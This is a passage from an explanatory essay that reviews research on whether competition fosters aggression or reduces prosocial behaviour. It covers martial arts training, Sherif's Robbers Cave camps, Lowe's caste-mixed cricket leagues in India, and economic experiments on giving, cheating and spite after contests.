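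In Trulson's study, aggression rose among boys who learnt to fight without the ethics. An Israeli study under fairly similar conditions gave boys aged 14 to 18 two sessions a week of karate, ju-jitsu and judo for six months, and found no significant change in aggression. Deng and colleagues place it among programmes with a stronger emphasis on combat. A two-year French study of 43 boys who did judo or karate reported an increase in aggression with judo, but it did not assign the boys at random.

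Deng and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support a simple division between traditional martial arts that calm children and competitive ones that make them aggressive. Their review excluded 172 records because they couldn't obtain the full text, and counting how many studies support each view gives a study of 39 boys the same weight as one of 298 pupils. Still, if ethical teaching had effects as large as Trulson reported, the later studies should have found a clearer pattern.

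Defenders of traditional training also point to research in which people who had trained for longer were less aggressive. *That Mild-Mannered Bruce Lee* (Trulson, Kim and Padgett, 1985) cites such research by T. A. Nosanchuk, and *Latent class analysis of aggression in martial arts and combat sports* (2025) lists several such studies. But the same pattern would appear if more hot-tempered beginners quit early, even if training had no effect on aggression.

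Moral teaching can at least change how children reason. In *Promoting Moral Growth in a Summer Sport Camp* (1986), Bredemeier, Weiss and colleagues randomly assigned 84 children aged five to seven to ordinary sports classes or to classes with one of two kinds of moral instruction. Bredemeier and Shields later cited the experiment as evidence that instructors can improve moral reasoning if they set out to. They think discussion matters most and that children learn little from a coach who only lectures.

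### When the boundary fails

Separate rules can prevent aggression from carrying over only if people can tell where the contest ends, which young children may find hard. Kavussanu and Ntoumanis describe a 1986 study of children in fourth to seventh grade. Boys who had done more high-contact sport, and girls who had done more medium-contact sport, said they were more inclined to be aggressive both in sport and in daily life. Bredemeier and Shields suggest that children this age may confuse forceful play with real aggression. It could also be that more aggressive children chose sports with more contact.

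Self-defence classes blur the boundary between the contest and life outside it for every student, because they teach techniques for use outside the gym. No bell or referee signals when force becomes acceptable there, so students have to judge for themselves whether they are under threat. The traditional taekwondo pledge puts some limit on that judgment, but Trulson describes some modern schools whose oath amounts to "might is right", which removes the limit.

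The boundary should also weaken if force is rewarded both in the contest and outside it, because players then have little reason to behave differently in the two settings. A boy who is suspended for knocking down a classmate learns a different lesson from one whose friends admire him for it, and the high fight rates among American football players may partly reflect such admiration.

Finally, some people may come to see dominance as part of who they are, rather than only as a goal for the match. Sport psychologists measure something close to this as ego orientation, which means feeling successful only when one outperforms others. Among 221 British college athletes, Kavussanu and Ntoumanis found that those who had played more seasons were more ego-oriented (a correlation of 0.26). More ego-oriented athletes were also more likely to say that deliberately hurting an opponent was appropriate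 (0.28). Someone who needs to beat others to feel successful could bring that need to work or to a marriage. But the athletes answered questions only about conduct during matches, and the link with seasons played may arise because people with a strong need to win stay in sport longer. Kavussanu and Ring's results are less worrying, since boys who said that their teammates competed with and mocked one another were no more antisocial towards opponents than other boys, and boys who said the same of their classmates were no more antisocial at school.

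## Robbers Cave and hostility between competing groups

Players who are never violent off the field may still come to hate the people they play against. Contests between teams make this easy because they give each player a side to be loyal to and a group of opponents to dislike. The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif had seen the effects of war in Turkey, and he thought rivalry could turn ordinary people against each other even if they had no history of prejudice. In 1948 he began planning an experiment at a boys' summer camp that would create such hostility and then end it.

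Psychologists now call Sherif's explanation realistic conflict theory. According to this theory, groups become hostile when they compete for something only one of them can have, such as land, jobs or a prize. Lecture slides from the University of Frankfurt quote a 1956 article in which Sherif predicted that this would happen even if every member was normal and well adjusted. He also thought hostile groups would make peace if they had to work together toward a "superordinate goal", something both wanted and neither could get alone.

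Sherif's theory concerns relations between groups rather than the character of their members. Platow and Hunter (2014), in *Necessarily collectivistic*, describe his long disagreement with the psychologist Gordon Allport, whose explanations of prejudice Sherif found too individualistic. If Sherif was right, competition can produce intense hostility without changing anyone's disposition, and the hostility should fade once the groups need each other.

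### The tournament

The best-known version of the experiment took place in 1954 at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma, with 22 boys. *Journey to Robbers Cave* (Bazar), an account based on the archives at the National Museum of Psychology, describes the boys as white, Protestant and middle-class, with two parents at home and average school records. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) adds that they had never met. The researchers posed as camp staff to watch the boys.

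At first two groups of eleven camped apart, and neither knew about the other. They hiked, swam and cooked together, and soon had their own leaders, songs and flags. One group named itself the Rattlers and the other the Eagles. Two homesick Eagles went home, leaving nine in that group. When the staff revealed that another group was in the park, both groups immediately wanted to challenge it. The Rattlers had already heard strangers playing on what they considered their ball field, and resented it.

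The tournament lasted four days and included baseball, tug-of-war, touch football, tent pitching and a treasure hunt. The winning group would get a trophy, and each of its members a medal and a four-bladed knife, while the losers would get nothing. The day before the tournament started, an Eagle whom the report calls Myers suggested making friends with the other boys so that nobody would bear a grudge. When the groups met for the first baseball game, Myers called one of the Rattlers "Dirty Shirt".

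For two days the winners of each event gave three cheers for the losers. But after losing the first tug-of-war, the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag. The next morning the Rattlers seized and burned an Eagle flag, and boys from the two groups got into fist fights. That night the Rattlers raided the Eagles' cabin, turned over beds and stole a pair of jeans, which they painted and carried as a flag. The Eagles raided them back with sticks and bats, then filled socks with rocks in case of another attack. When the Eagles won the tournament, the Rattlers stole their knives and medals, and the staff had to drag the boys apart. By then neither group wanted to eat in the same hall as the other.

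Some of the angriest boys at the first baseball game weren't playing in it. The Rattlers had more players than they needed, so two sat out. Sherif and colleagues report that one of them cursed the Eagles the loudest, and that the other arrived late and began shouting insults before he had spoken to any of the Eagles. The two boys seem to have been hostile because their group was. Short-lived arousal and frustration can't easily explain their behaviour, because neither had a racing heart from playing or had been personally blocked by an opponent.

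### From food fights to a shared bus

Sherif's team first tried simply bringing the groups together. The boys met seven times over two days, including for meals, two short films and firecrackers on the Fourth of July. They sat with their own groups, jeered, and threw mashed potato at each other.

The staff then staged problems that took both groups to solve. They shut a valve on the camp's water tank, piled boulders over it and told the boys something was wrong with the supply. Bazar recounts that the groups shared tools to find the fault but turned hostile again at the next meal. Later the groups pulled a stalled truck that was carrying their food and worked out how to pay for a film they both wanted to see. The insults gradually stopped. Most of the boys chose to go home on the same bus, and on the way the Rattlers spent a five-dollar prize on malted milk for everyone, although they could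 have used it to buy all the snacks they wanted for themselves.

The staff asked the boys to name their friends and the people they most disliked, after the tournament and again after the shared tasks. The boys also rated each group on qualities such as bravery and sneakiness.

| Measure | After the tournament | After the shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rattlers' friendship choices that went to Eagles | 6.4% | 36.4% |
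| Eagles' friendship choices that went to Rattlers | 7.5% | 26.8% |
| Rattlers' "most disliked" choices that went to Eagles | 75% | 15% |
| Eagles' "most disliked" choices that went to Rattlers | 95% | 47.1% |
| Rattlers' ratings of Eagles that were unfavourable | 53% | 4.5% |
| Eagles' ratings of Rattlers that were unfavourable | 76.9% | 22.6% |

The original report prints 23.2% for the Eagles' later friendship choices, but its own counts, 15 choices out of 56, give 26.8%.

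The friendship figures are the weakest evidence of hostility. Sherif and colleagues found that about 93% of the boys' friendship choices after the tournament went to members of their own group. But each boy had spent the first part of the camp with his own group and had not met the other, so he would probably have named the same friends without a tournament. The researchers didn't ask about friendships before the tournament because they feared that asking three times would make the boys suspicious, so we can't tell how much the competition changed the boys' friendships.

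The dislikes are stronger evidence of hostility. People usually dislike something about those they live with, yet when the Eagles named boys they disliked, 95% of their choices were Rattlers. The reconciliation was also incomplete. If the Rattlers had chosen friends at random from the other 19 boys, 47% of their choices would have been Eagles, but the actual share at the end of camp was still well below that.

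The effect of the shared tasks is harder to judge. The two days of mere contact came immediately after the raids, and on the first day the Eagles found their burnt flag in the water where they swam. The shared tasks came later, when tempers might have cooled anyway and there was no longer a prize to fight over. A second camp with the same tournament but no shared tasks would have separated the effect of the tasks from that of time. Sherif's team reported that most of the changes in the table were statistically significant, but the tests compared the choices of twenty boys in a single camp, who constantly influenced one another.

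Hostility also outlasted the conflict of interest that was supposed to cause it. The groups were still trading insults days after the Eagles had won the knives. By then each side had real grievances, because the other had wrecked its cabin and burned its flag. Competition may have started a feud that retaliation then kept going. Most school tournaments don't involve this kind of retaliation, so they may produce much less hostility from the same conflict of interest.

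### The camps Sherif talked about less

Robbers Cave was the third of Sherif's camps. At the first, in Connecticut in 1949, the staff let the boys make friends and then split the friends between two groups. Competition still led to conflict. The researchers tried to reconcile the groups by having them play together against an outside softball team. Bazar reports that this brought only a temporary peace and turned the boys against a third group.

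The second camp, at Middle Grove in New York in 1953, also let the boys make friends before dividing them, but this time they would not turn on each other. Platow and Hunter describe sportsmanship and help between the groups. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014), which draws on the researchers' records and interviews with former campers and staff, reports that a senior counsellor called the boys on one winning team "soft" when they congratulated their opponents. With time running out, some of the staff pulled down a tent in the hope that one group would blame the other. A staff member who objected told Perry that the experiment was supposed to be like watching a rat in a maze, without pushing the rat.

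Instead the boys blamed the adults and accused them of favouritism. One boy found a staff notebook with detailed observations of the groups, which confirmed a rumour that the camp was an experiment. Sherif stopped the study. His team later reported only that the boys had attributed the source of friction to the camp administration, and didn't mention the tent in that passage. When Sherif spoke about the camps in later years, he concentrated on the 1954 one.

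Staff shaped events at Robbers Cave too. O. J. Harvey, who organised it, chose athletic boys because he and Sherif expected them to be more competitive and more willing to disparage their opponents. Perry writes that staff supplied matches for flag burning, took photographs during raids and were present while the boys planned them, but according to the original report, an Eagle found the matches. Sherif's team openly reported some manipulation. The staff gave the Eagles extra points to keep the scores close, and then laid out the treasure hunt so that the Eagles would win, because the staff feared that a defeat would send more homesick boys home. They also arranged for the Rattlers to finish breakfast first and discover their burnt flag before the Eagles arrived.

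The psychologist Michael Billig argued in 1976 that the experimenters were a third group in the camps. According to PsyBlog's summary, he saw them as the most powerful group, with an interest in conflict between the other two. This matters because the boys looked to the men for guidance. A boy who saw an adult photograph a raid and say nothing could reasonably conclude that raiding was allowed. The staff did step in when someone might get hurt, breaking up fist fights and stopping the Eagles from retaliating with rocks. But a coach at an ordinary camp would probably have intervened earlier, when the first flag was burnt.

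Sherif's defenders, such as Platow and Hunter, read the 1953 camp at Middle Grove differently, as a useful comparison with Robbers Cave. The boys at Middle Grove made friends and came to see themselves as one group before they competed, whereas the boys at Robbers Cave had no chance to do so. On this view, competition causes hostility between strangers, and earlier friendship prevents it.

This is plausible, but the boys at the 1949 camp in Connecticut also made friends first and still fought. The boys at Middle Grove, in New York, also had a common enemy in the staff. Resentment of unfair adults could have united them, just as an outside softball team briefly united the boys in Connecticut. The camps also had different boys, places and staff, any of which could explain why one turned violent and another didn't.

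### Boys in Lebanon and a troop of scouts

Later attempts to repeat the experiment were just as inconsistent. In the 1960s the psychologist Lutfy Diab ran a similar camp in Lebanon for 18 Muslim and Christian boys, with both religions in each of his two groups. The rivalry became so violent that he ended the camp before he could try to reconcile them. The boys fought as members of their new groups rather than as Muslims and Christians, which supports Sherif's claim that a contest can create hostility between groups with no earlier quarrel.

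Tyerman and Spencer's *A Critical Test of the Sherifs' Robber's Cave Experiments* (1983) reported a milder outcome among scouts who already knew each other. Platow and Hunter say that these groups, too, competed in a friendly way. Solidarity within the scouts' groups fell during camp, whereas realistic conflict theory predicts that rivalry will bring each group closer together. But the scouts responded to appeals for cooperation much as Sherif would have expected.

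The scouts' friendships could explain the difference, and so could scouting's rules and its leaders, who expect boys to behave. Either way, competition between groups doesn't reliably produce hostility. Many people who compete for years are more like the scouts than the Rattlers, because they meet the same opponents every season and may go to school with some of them.

### How far the hostility spread

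All the measures at Robbers Cave concerned the rival group. The researchers didn't test how the boys treated strangers and left only a few anecdotes about it. On the day after the last raid, the Eagles went to a lake where other people were swimming. They kept to themselves, and the only exchange came when Lane, a boy who had been in a fist fight with a Rattler the evening before, bumped into someone and said "Excuse me". But a Rattler who saw fishermen near his group's swimming hole complained that they were taking "our fish". His possessiveness had spread to people outside the tournament, though he didn't attack them.

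The boys were sometimes aggressive within their own groups as well. The Eagles' new leader, Mason, threatened to beat up teammates who didn't try harder, and hit Lane for not helping to tidy the cabin, which earned points in the contest. After losing a baseball game, the Rattlers turned on one another until their leader made a joke of it. These quarrels were about the contest itself and passed quickly.

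Nobody checked whether the boys fought more at school that autumn. Perry found a few former campers decades later, and none of them remembered their camp as a happy event. One man, Walt, was still uneasy about helping to smash a piano with bricks, and called his behaviour "very much out of character for me". His remark suggests that a camp can make a boy do things he later regrets without making him a more destructive adult. But a few memories collected half a century later can't rule out a lasting change in other boys.

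The camps therefore provide evidence of strong hostility towards rivals that lasted for days or weeks and that the researchers could largely reverse, but almost no evidence of a lasting readiness to harm people in general.

### Teammates and opponents in Indian cricket

*Types of Contact* (Lowe, 2020) avoided many of Sherif's problems by randomly assigning far more people, and it measured behaviour after the contest was over. Lowe recruited 1,261 men aged 14 to 30 in eight rural areas near Varanasi in northern India, in roughly equal numbers from three broad caste groups that often live in separate hamlets. Many of the men were already hostile to other castes. One upper-caste man asked for teammates from his own hamlet and said he would beat a lower-caste teammate "a lot".

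Lowe randomly chose 800 of the men to play in eight cricket leagues, each lasting about a month. The other 461 formed a comparison group, although some filled in for absent players. Each league had twenty teams of five, and about a third of the teams contained men from only one caste group. Each team played eight opponents, also chosen at random. One to three weeks after each league ended, the men named their friends and did exercises that measured favouritism, trade and trust.

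Mixed teams improved relations between the castes. *Collaborative versus adversarial contact* (2021), a summary by the American Economic Association, reports that men whose teammates all came from other castes made about one more friend from another caste than men who had no such teammates. Lowe also found that mixed teams reduced favouritism by up to a third when men voted on who should receive professional coaching, and increased trade between castes by up to 21%. Paying men for their own performance instead of their team's didn't undo these benefits.

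Opponents had the reverse effect on friendship. According to the AEA, men who faced only opponents from other castes had 3.5 fewer friends from other castes than men who faced only opponents from their own. They also appeared to trade less with other castes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Some of the lost friendships were with men the player had never faced, so ill feeling from the contest had spread beyond opponents, along caste lines. Sherif's camps could not establish that this happens. Interactions with opponents from another caste were 50 percentage points more likely to be hostile than those with teammates from another caste. Lowe suggests that players blamed caste for behaviour that came from trying to win. If so, Levine's model would allow a man to become colder towards a whole caste while treating everyone else as before.

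However, the figure of 3.5 friends overstates the effect on most players. With three caste groups of similar size and eight randomly chosen opposing teams, about two-thirds of a typical man's opponents would have been from other castes, and almost nobody would have faced only his own caste or only other castes. If the effect is proportional, a man whose share of other-caste opponents was ten percentage points higher would have had about 0.35 fewer friends.

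When choosing teammates for a future match with prize money, men who had faced more opponents from other castes picked more players from those castes, apparently because they had learnt who was good at cricket. This effect disappeared without prize money, which suggests that they respected their opponents' skill but didn't want their company.

Taking part in a league improved relations between castes overall. Players in mixed teams made more friends from other castes and traded more with them than men in the comparison group did. Even players in single-caste teams did slightly better than the comparison group, although they met other castes mainly as opponents. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate that players lost several friends by facing other castes. The leagues may have had benefits that offset this harm, such as getting men out of their hamlets and onto the same field. The estimate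 may also be unreliable when extrapolated to a man who faced no opponents from other castes.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that opponents and teammates have different effects, but it provides little evidence that competition between groups does more harm than no contact at all. It also measured friendship, trade and trust rather than aggression, and a man who names fewer friends from another caste may only be avoiding its members.

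### Paying to hurt a rival platoon

Competition can also make people harm rivals when they gain nothing by it. *Group Membership, Competition, and Altruistic versus Antisocial Punishment* (Goette, Huffman and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment with 525 Swiss Army officers. The army had randomly assigned them to platoons for a four-week course, and the experiment took place in the third week, after they had spent most of their waking hours with their platoon.

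Two officers each received 20 points and chose whether to keep them or pass them all to the other, which doubled them. Both would end up with 40 if both passed their points, but each could do better by keeping his own. Other officers, with 70 points each, could then spend points to punish a player, who lost three points for each one spent. Choices were anonymous, and the army course was over before anyone learnt the results.

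In one condition, the platoons didn't compete. In the other, every member of the platoon whose players earned the most received 20 extra points, worth five Swiss francs. The researchers determined which platoon had won before subtracting any punishment, so punishing a rival could not help a platoon win.

Without competition, officers punished players mainly for keeping their points, especially when the victim belonged to the punisher's own platoon. They were no harsher towards other platoons in general. With competition, they punished members of other platoons more heavily than members of their own, even when the member of the other platoon had cooperated. Envy doesn't explain this well, because a cooperating rival finished with 40 points, or 60 if his platoon won the bonus, which is less than the 70 the punisher started with.

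On the scale of weights on others' payoff, paying 1 to take 3 from someone is worthwhile only if that person's payoff has a weight below about −0.33:

−1 − 3w > 0 only if w < −1/3

Officers who paid to harm a cooperative rival were therefore spiteful by this measure, unless they had another reason to punish him. Paying to harm a rival is closer to aggression than anything Lowe measured, and a prize of only five francs was enough to produce it.

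But the people they harmed belonged to competing platoons, and the officers made their choices while the bonus was still undecided. The experiment can't show whether they would have treated an uninvolved stranger, or the same rivals a week later, the same way. Goette and colleagues had published the results without competition in 2006. If the two conditions involved different intakes of officers, differences between the intakes might explain part of the result.

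This spite did not show in how often the officers cooperated. Competition doubled the gap between cooperation with their own platoon and with others, from 18 to 36 percentage points, but only because officers cooperated more with their own platoon. They cooperated with rivals no less often than before.

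## Behaviour after competitive and cooperative rewards

At Robbers Cave, a prize that only one group could win set the two groups of boys against each other, and tasks that needed both groups drew them together. Payment can also set two individuals against each other or give them a shared goal, without raids or team loyalty. An employer can pay people for their own work, for beating a colleague or for what they produce together. Economists and psychologists have used such payments to test whether competing changes how people behave in a later task.

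### Goals that rise or fall together

The social psychologist Morton Deutsch set out the theory behind these comparisons in 1949. He classified situations by how people's goals are linked. The link is positive if one person can reach her goal only when the others reach theirs, as with rowers in the same boat. It is negative if one person's success makes the others less likely to succeed, as with candidates for a single job.

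According to Deutsch, people with positively linked goals accept each other's work in place of their own, welcome each other's help, and are open to suggestions. A rower is glad when a teammate pulls harder and will take the teammate's advice on technique. A job candidate gains nothing from a rival's preparation, dislikes hearing about it, and has good reason to distrust the rival's interview tips.

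Deutsch tested the theory on 50 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in ten groups of five that met weekly to solve puzzles and discuss problems. In half the groups, all five members received the same grade, which depended on how their group compared with others. In the other half, each member's grade depended on their rank within the group. Students who shared a grade coordinated better and were friendlier to one another.

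This experiment compared people while the rewards still applied, so it didn't measure whether their behaviour carried over once the rewards ended. A student whose grade depends on outdoing the person beside him has a reason to withhold help, and that reason disappears when the course ends. Deutsch's theory concerns people whose goals are linked, so it doesn't by itself predict that competitors will treat strangers worse when their goals aren't linked.

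### One task paid three ways

Gioia (2024), in *Incentive-Induced Social Tie and Subsequent Altruism and Cooperation*, paired 160 students in an experiment at the University of Edinburgh and varied how one partner's success affected the other's pay. The students had five minutes to identify the value and country of euro coins on a screen. Some earned £0.20 for each coin they identified themselves. Others shared their earnings equally with their partner, so each received £0.10 for every coin that either of them identified. In the remaining pairs, the student with the higher score earned £0.40 per coin and the other earned nothing.

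Suppose Ann identifies 25 coins, which was about the average. The table shows her earnings if her partner Beth identifies 22 coins and if Beth identifies 26.

| Payment | Ann earns if Beth gets 22 | Ann earns if Beth gets 26 | Change for Ann | Change for Beth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By own output | £5.00 | £5.00 | £0 | +£0.80 |
| By joint output | £4.70 | £5.10 | +£0.40 | +£0.40 |
| By rank | £10.00 | £0 | −£10.00 | +£10.40 |

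If Ann puts a weight of 0.3 on Beth's money, Beth's improvement is worth +£0.24 to Ann (0 + 0.3 × 0.80) when each is paid by her own output, +£0.52 under joint pay and −£6.88 under pay by rank. Under pay by rank, Ann would welcome the improvement only if her weight were above 0.96, which would mean caring about Beth's money almost as much as her own. Under joint pay, she would welcome it unless her weight were below −1.

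A contest can lead a kind person to hope that a rival fails, or a spiteful person to cheer on a teammate, without changing how much either cares about other people's welfare. To find out whether the contest has changed how much they care, researchers have to offer them a new choice that doesn't affect who wins.

### Giving to strangers after a contest

Buser and Dreber (2016), in *The Flipside of Comparative Payment Schemes*, offered such a choice to 1,700 Americans online. Participants first spent two minutes dragging sliders to the 50 mark on scales of different lengths. A control group earned 4 cents per slider. Competitors earned 16 cents per slider if they beat three other people and nothing otherwise.

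Each participant then received 80 cents and decided how much to put into a common pool with three people who had not been in the contest with them. The experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally among the four. The competitors, who didn't yet know whether they had won, contributed 46 cents on average, compared with 52 cents in the control group, a difference of roughly 0.17 SD.

Each cent in the pool cost the giver half a cent and brought the other three people one and a half cents between them. Leaving aside what the giver expects from the others, contributing is worthwhile if

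−0.5 + 1.5w > 0, or w > 1/3

The game can therefore detect a fall in generosity from a weight of 0.4 to 0.3, but not spite, because players can't contribute less than zero.

Competition may not have caused the fall in contributions. In another condition, Buser and Dreber picked one person in four at random to earn 16 cents per slider and paid the rest nothing. Participants in this condition contributed 45 cents, about as little as the competitors, though they had no opponent. Another group competed and learnt the result before contributing. They gave 42 cents on average (winners gave 44 and losers 42), so disappointment at losing can't be the whole explanation.

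Buser and Dreber suggest that unequal pay makes people compare themselves with others, which brings selfish or competitive norms to mind. They tested this on 1,605 new participants, who unscrambled sentences for a fixed rate and never competed. Those whose sentences contained words such as "rivalry" and "tournament" later contributed about 7 cents less. But telling people they would be in a group of four throughout the study also lowered contributions, by about 8 cents.

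That last result suggests another explanation for the lower contributions in the lottery. People were explicitly told in the lottery instructions, but not in the contest instructions, that they were in a group with three others. Buser and Dreber note that mentioning a group may have lowered contributions in the lottery, while thoughts of competition lowered them in the contest. But experiments that try to change behaviour by exposing people to particular words have often failed to replicate.

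Moyal and Ritov (2020), in *The effect of contest participation and contest outcome on subsequent prosocial behavior*, found a different pattern. Their online participants answered sixteen questions, either alone or against an opponent. The prize was entry to a raffle for a $5 gift card. The experimenters picked the winners at random, so winners were no more able or hard-working than losers. Participants then divided money with someone who had not been their opponent.

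| Group | Hypothetical gift out of $10 (357 people) | Real gift out of $1 (369 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No contest | $3.36 | 22 cents |
| Losers | $2.97 | 20 cents |
| Winners | $2.37 | 14 cents |

Winners gave less than people who had not competed, but losers gave about the same. With real money, competitors as a whole gave 0.22 SD less than non-competitors, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

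Moyal and Ritov also checked whether the raffle alone could have made people less generous by giving some participants a random chance to enter it without playing any game. This had no effect on gifts. The result may differ from Buser and Dreber's lottery result because the raffle offered a small windfall to people who had done nothing for it, whereas the lottery left three-quarters of people unpaid for work they had just completed. Being denied pay, or keeping it while others lost theirs, could matter more than chance itself.

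In a fourth experiment, participants who had won or lost a contest divided work instead of money. They chose how many of ten tedious translation questions to answer themselves, leaving the rest to a new partner. When the instructions described this as helping the partner, winners took on 2.8 questions and losers 3.5. When they described it as dividing a shared task, winners took on 3.9 and losers 3.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

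If winning had made people care less about others' payoffs, winners should have done less work under either description. It seems more likely that winners felt less obliged to do a favour but still accepted that a shared job calls for a fair split. Moyal and Ritov suggest that people may also carry over the competitive approach that suited the contest because they haven't yet adjusted to the new situation. Either change is very different from a wish to hurt someone. Participants could be stingy or lazy, but they could not make the other person worse off than before.

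### Do winners cheat more?

Taking money from someone is closer to harming them than refusing to give it. The best-known evidence that contests lead people to take money is *Winning a competition predicts dishonest behavior* (Schurr and Ritov, 2016). Israeli students competed in pairs on a perceptual test, and the winners received earbuds. Each student then rolled two dice under a cup, looked at them through a hole in the bottom, and was supposed to take one shekel per spot from a packet of twelve. The rest went to another student, who was not the former opponent. Nobody else could see the dice, so students could take more than they had rolled.

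An honest group should average 7 shekels. Scientific American's *How Winning Leads to Cheating* reports that winners took 8.75 on average. Losers took about 6.5, according to Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *The Science Behind Dishonesty*. Schurr and Ritov found no such difference when chance decided the winner or when people had met a personal target. They proposed that beating someone makes people feel entitled to more.

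The samples were very small. Colman, Pulford and colleagues (2022), in *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?*, point out that only 23 people rolled dice in the comparison group without a contest, and that people had not been randomly assigned to that group or to the contest. They repeated the experiment with 259 British students, randomly assigned to win, lose or do the test without competing. The students received 25 pence for each spot they reported, so dividing their average payment in pence by 25 gives the average roll they claimed.

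| Experiment | Winners | Losers | No contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schurr and Ritov | 8.75 | about 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Colman and colleagues | 8.5 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The British winners cheated almost as much as the Israeli ones, but the original effect disappeared because the other British participants cheated too. In a second experiment, run online with 275 students, winners and losers both claimed an average of 5.7 heads in ten coin tosses. People who had not competed, but whose cheating also left another person worse off, claimed 5.9. Winners felt no more entitled than the other groups.

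Colman and colleagues conclude that winners don't cheat more than others. Their evidence rules out a difference as large as the one in the Israeli study, which was close to one SD, but not a small one. In the dice experiment, winners claimed about 0.14 SD more than people who had not competed, with a margin of error of 0.3 SD.

Even a clear increase in cheating would not show that people had become more aggressive. Each shekel a cheat gains costs the other student one shekel, so anyone who values her own money more than a stranger's has a reason to lie. Most people are held back by a dislike of dishonesty. A winner who cheats may care less about the rule against lying, or may want the money more, without wanting the stranger to lose it.

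### Unequal prizes and signs of spite

Two experiments measured how people treated their former rival, so the results may reflect a grudge or a low opinion of that person as well as any change in general generosity.

Grosch, Ibañez and Viceisza (2022), in *Competition and prosociality*, tested 619 workers at a Ghanaian banana exporter whose managers were considering new bonuses. The workers spent eight minutes assembling ballpoint pens. Under competitive pay, the member of each pair who assembled more pens received the larger of two payments. Under threshold pay, anyone who assembled at least 40 pens received the larger payment, so both members of a pair could receive it. A third scheme assigned the larger payment at random. The two payments were either 15 and 5 cedis or 12 and 8 cedis, when a day's wage was about 18 cedis.

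Before and after this task, the workers contributed to a common pool with their partner and made six choices, designed by Murphy and colleagues, that measure how much weight a person puts on someone else's payoff. When the payments were 15 and 5, competition lowered both measures by about 0.14 SD relative to threshold pay. When they were 12 and 8, competition made no detectable difference.

The comparison with threshold pay separates the effect of beating someone from the effect of earning a reward. People who had won 15 cedis by defeating their partner contributed less than people who had earned the same amount by reaching the target. Grosch and colleagues suggest that a bigger gap between prizes creates more rivalry. Random pay and competition had similar effects on contributions, as in the American experiment, but competition lowered the angle from the six choices more.

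The role of the prize gap is less certain than the separate results suggest. When Grosch and colleagues pooled the two prize levels, competition had no significant effect on either measure. They had expected a stronger effect with unequal prizes, which makes the pattern more credible than one noticed only afterwards, but it still needs to be replicated.

The Ghanaian workers became less generous but not spiteful. Their average angle before the task was 22 degrees, and competition with unequal prizes lowered it by about 4 degrees compared with threshold pay, which would still leave it well above zero. The measure classified nobody in the sample as competitive, meaning willing to give up money to widen the gap with another person. The company nevertheless decided against competitive bonuses.

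The Edinburgh experiment was better suited to detecting spite. After the coin task, students made 44 choices between two ways of paying themselves and their partner. Some offered ordinary opportunities for generosity, in which helping the partner cost the chooser money. Others included pairs of options like these:

- 8 euros for each student's own account and 6 for the partner, or 8 and 9. Choosing the 6 saves nothing, so it makes sense only for someone with a negative weight on the partner's money.
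- 7 euros for oneself and 7.50 for the partner, or 8 and 9. Choosing the smaller amounts costs the chooser 1 euro and the partner 1.50. With a fixed weight, this makes sense only if w is below −2/3.

Students who had shared their earnings were the most generous to their partner. Across all the choices, students treated former rivals no worse than partners who had earned their money independently. But in choices like the two above, students who had competed were the least likely to pick the option that was better for their partner. Gioia interprets this as envy when hurting the partner cost the student nothing, and as spite when it cost them money.

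Students gave up money to hurt a partner mainly when the option that paid both of them more would have left the partner ahead. They almost never did so when the partner would have less than they did under both options. A fixed weight below −2/3 would lead to the same choice in both cases, so it doesn't describe these students well. They seem to have disliked falling behind a rival rather than wanting the rival to suffer regardless of who was ahead.

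This is the clearest sign of willingness to harm among the payment experiments, but the evidence is weak. Only 24 students under each payment scheme made these choices first, before any other task could influence them. The screen also still called the partner a "competitor" or "teammate" while they chose, which may have led students to keep competing or to guess what the experimenter expected.

It is equally unclear how far the benefits of cooperative pay extend. Students were generous to the person who had just helped them earn money, and Gioia found that some of this generosity came from weaker performers repaying stronger ones. In Goette and colleagues' study, Swiss officers cooperated more within their own platoon when it competed with another, but did not cooperate more with outsiders. Buser and Dreber describe an experiment by Janna Ter Meer in which contests made people more likely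 to deceive the same opponent later, but cooperative pay made them no more honest than pay for individual output did.

### Why winners behave worse in some studies and losers in others

These experiments disagree about who behaves worse after a contest:

| Experiment | Whom the later choice affected | Winners compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Buser and Dreber | Strangers | Gave 2 cents more than losers, a difference chance could produce |
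| Moyal and Ritov, real money | A stranger | Gave 6 cents less than losers |
| Schurr and Ritov | A fellow student, not the opponent | Cheated more than losers |
| Colman and colleagues | A different opponent | Cheated about as much as losers |
| Grosch and colleagues | The opponent | Contributed less than people who earned the same by reaching a target |
| Gioia | The opponent | Gave more than people paid for their own output |

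Other studies make the evidence harder to interpret. Moyal and Ritov describe an experiment by Kidd, Nicholas and Rai in which winners gave more to charity than the people they had beaten. Buser and Dreber cite an experiment by Daniel Chen in which losers became less likely to give 10 cents to charity, while winners did not.

Each result has a plausible explanation. Kidd's winners had earned more money than the losers, so they had more to give. Gioia's winners knew that their partner had earned nothing from the coin task, and may have wanted to make up for it. Moyal and Ritov's winners had only a raffle entry and faced a stranger who had not lost to them. But the experiments differ in so many ways that researchers could find a similar explanation for almost any pattern of results.

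The 45 experiments that Huber and colleagues ran are a better guide than any of these studies alone. The organisers randomly assigned the 18,123 participants to a design and to its competitive or control condition. They fixed the analysis in advance and reported every design, so the average doesn't depend on which results were published. Competition worsened moral behaviour by 0.086 SD (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). The effects of contests on giving described above, at roughly 0.14 to 0.3 SD, are all larger, as we would expect if striking results are easier to publish.

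The average conceals a great deal of variation. In the standardised analysis, seven of the 45 designs gave at least some statistical evidence of harm, two gave evidence of improvement, and the other 36 gave no clear answer. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169. If these true effects follow a bell curve, competition improves behaviour in about three designs out of ten:

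share of designs with an improvement = P(Z > 0.086/0.169) ≈ 0.31

where Z is a standard normal variable. More participants wouldn't remove this problem. Even a perfectly precise experiment could have a true effect anywhere from −0.42 to +0.25 SD, depending on its design.

The existing studies give little reason to believe that either winning or losing generally makes people behave worse. If winners and losers behaved equally well on average, but the difference between them varied across designs as much as the effect of competition does, two experiments about the size of those by Buser and Dreber and by Moyal and Ritov would differ by at least 0.3 SD nearly 30% of the time. The results of these two experiments differ by about that much, so their disagreement is not surprising.

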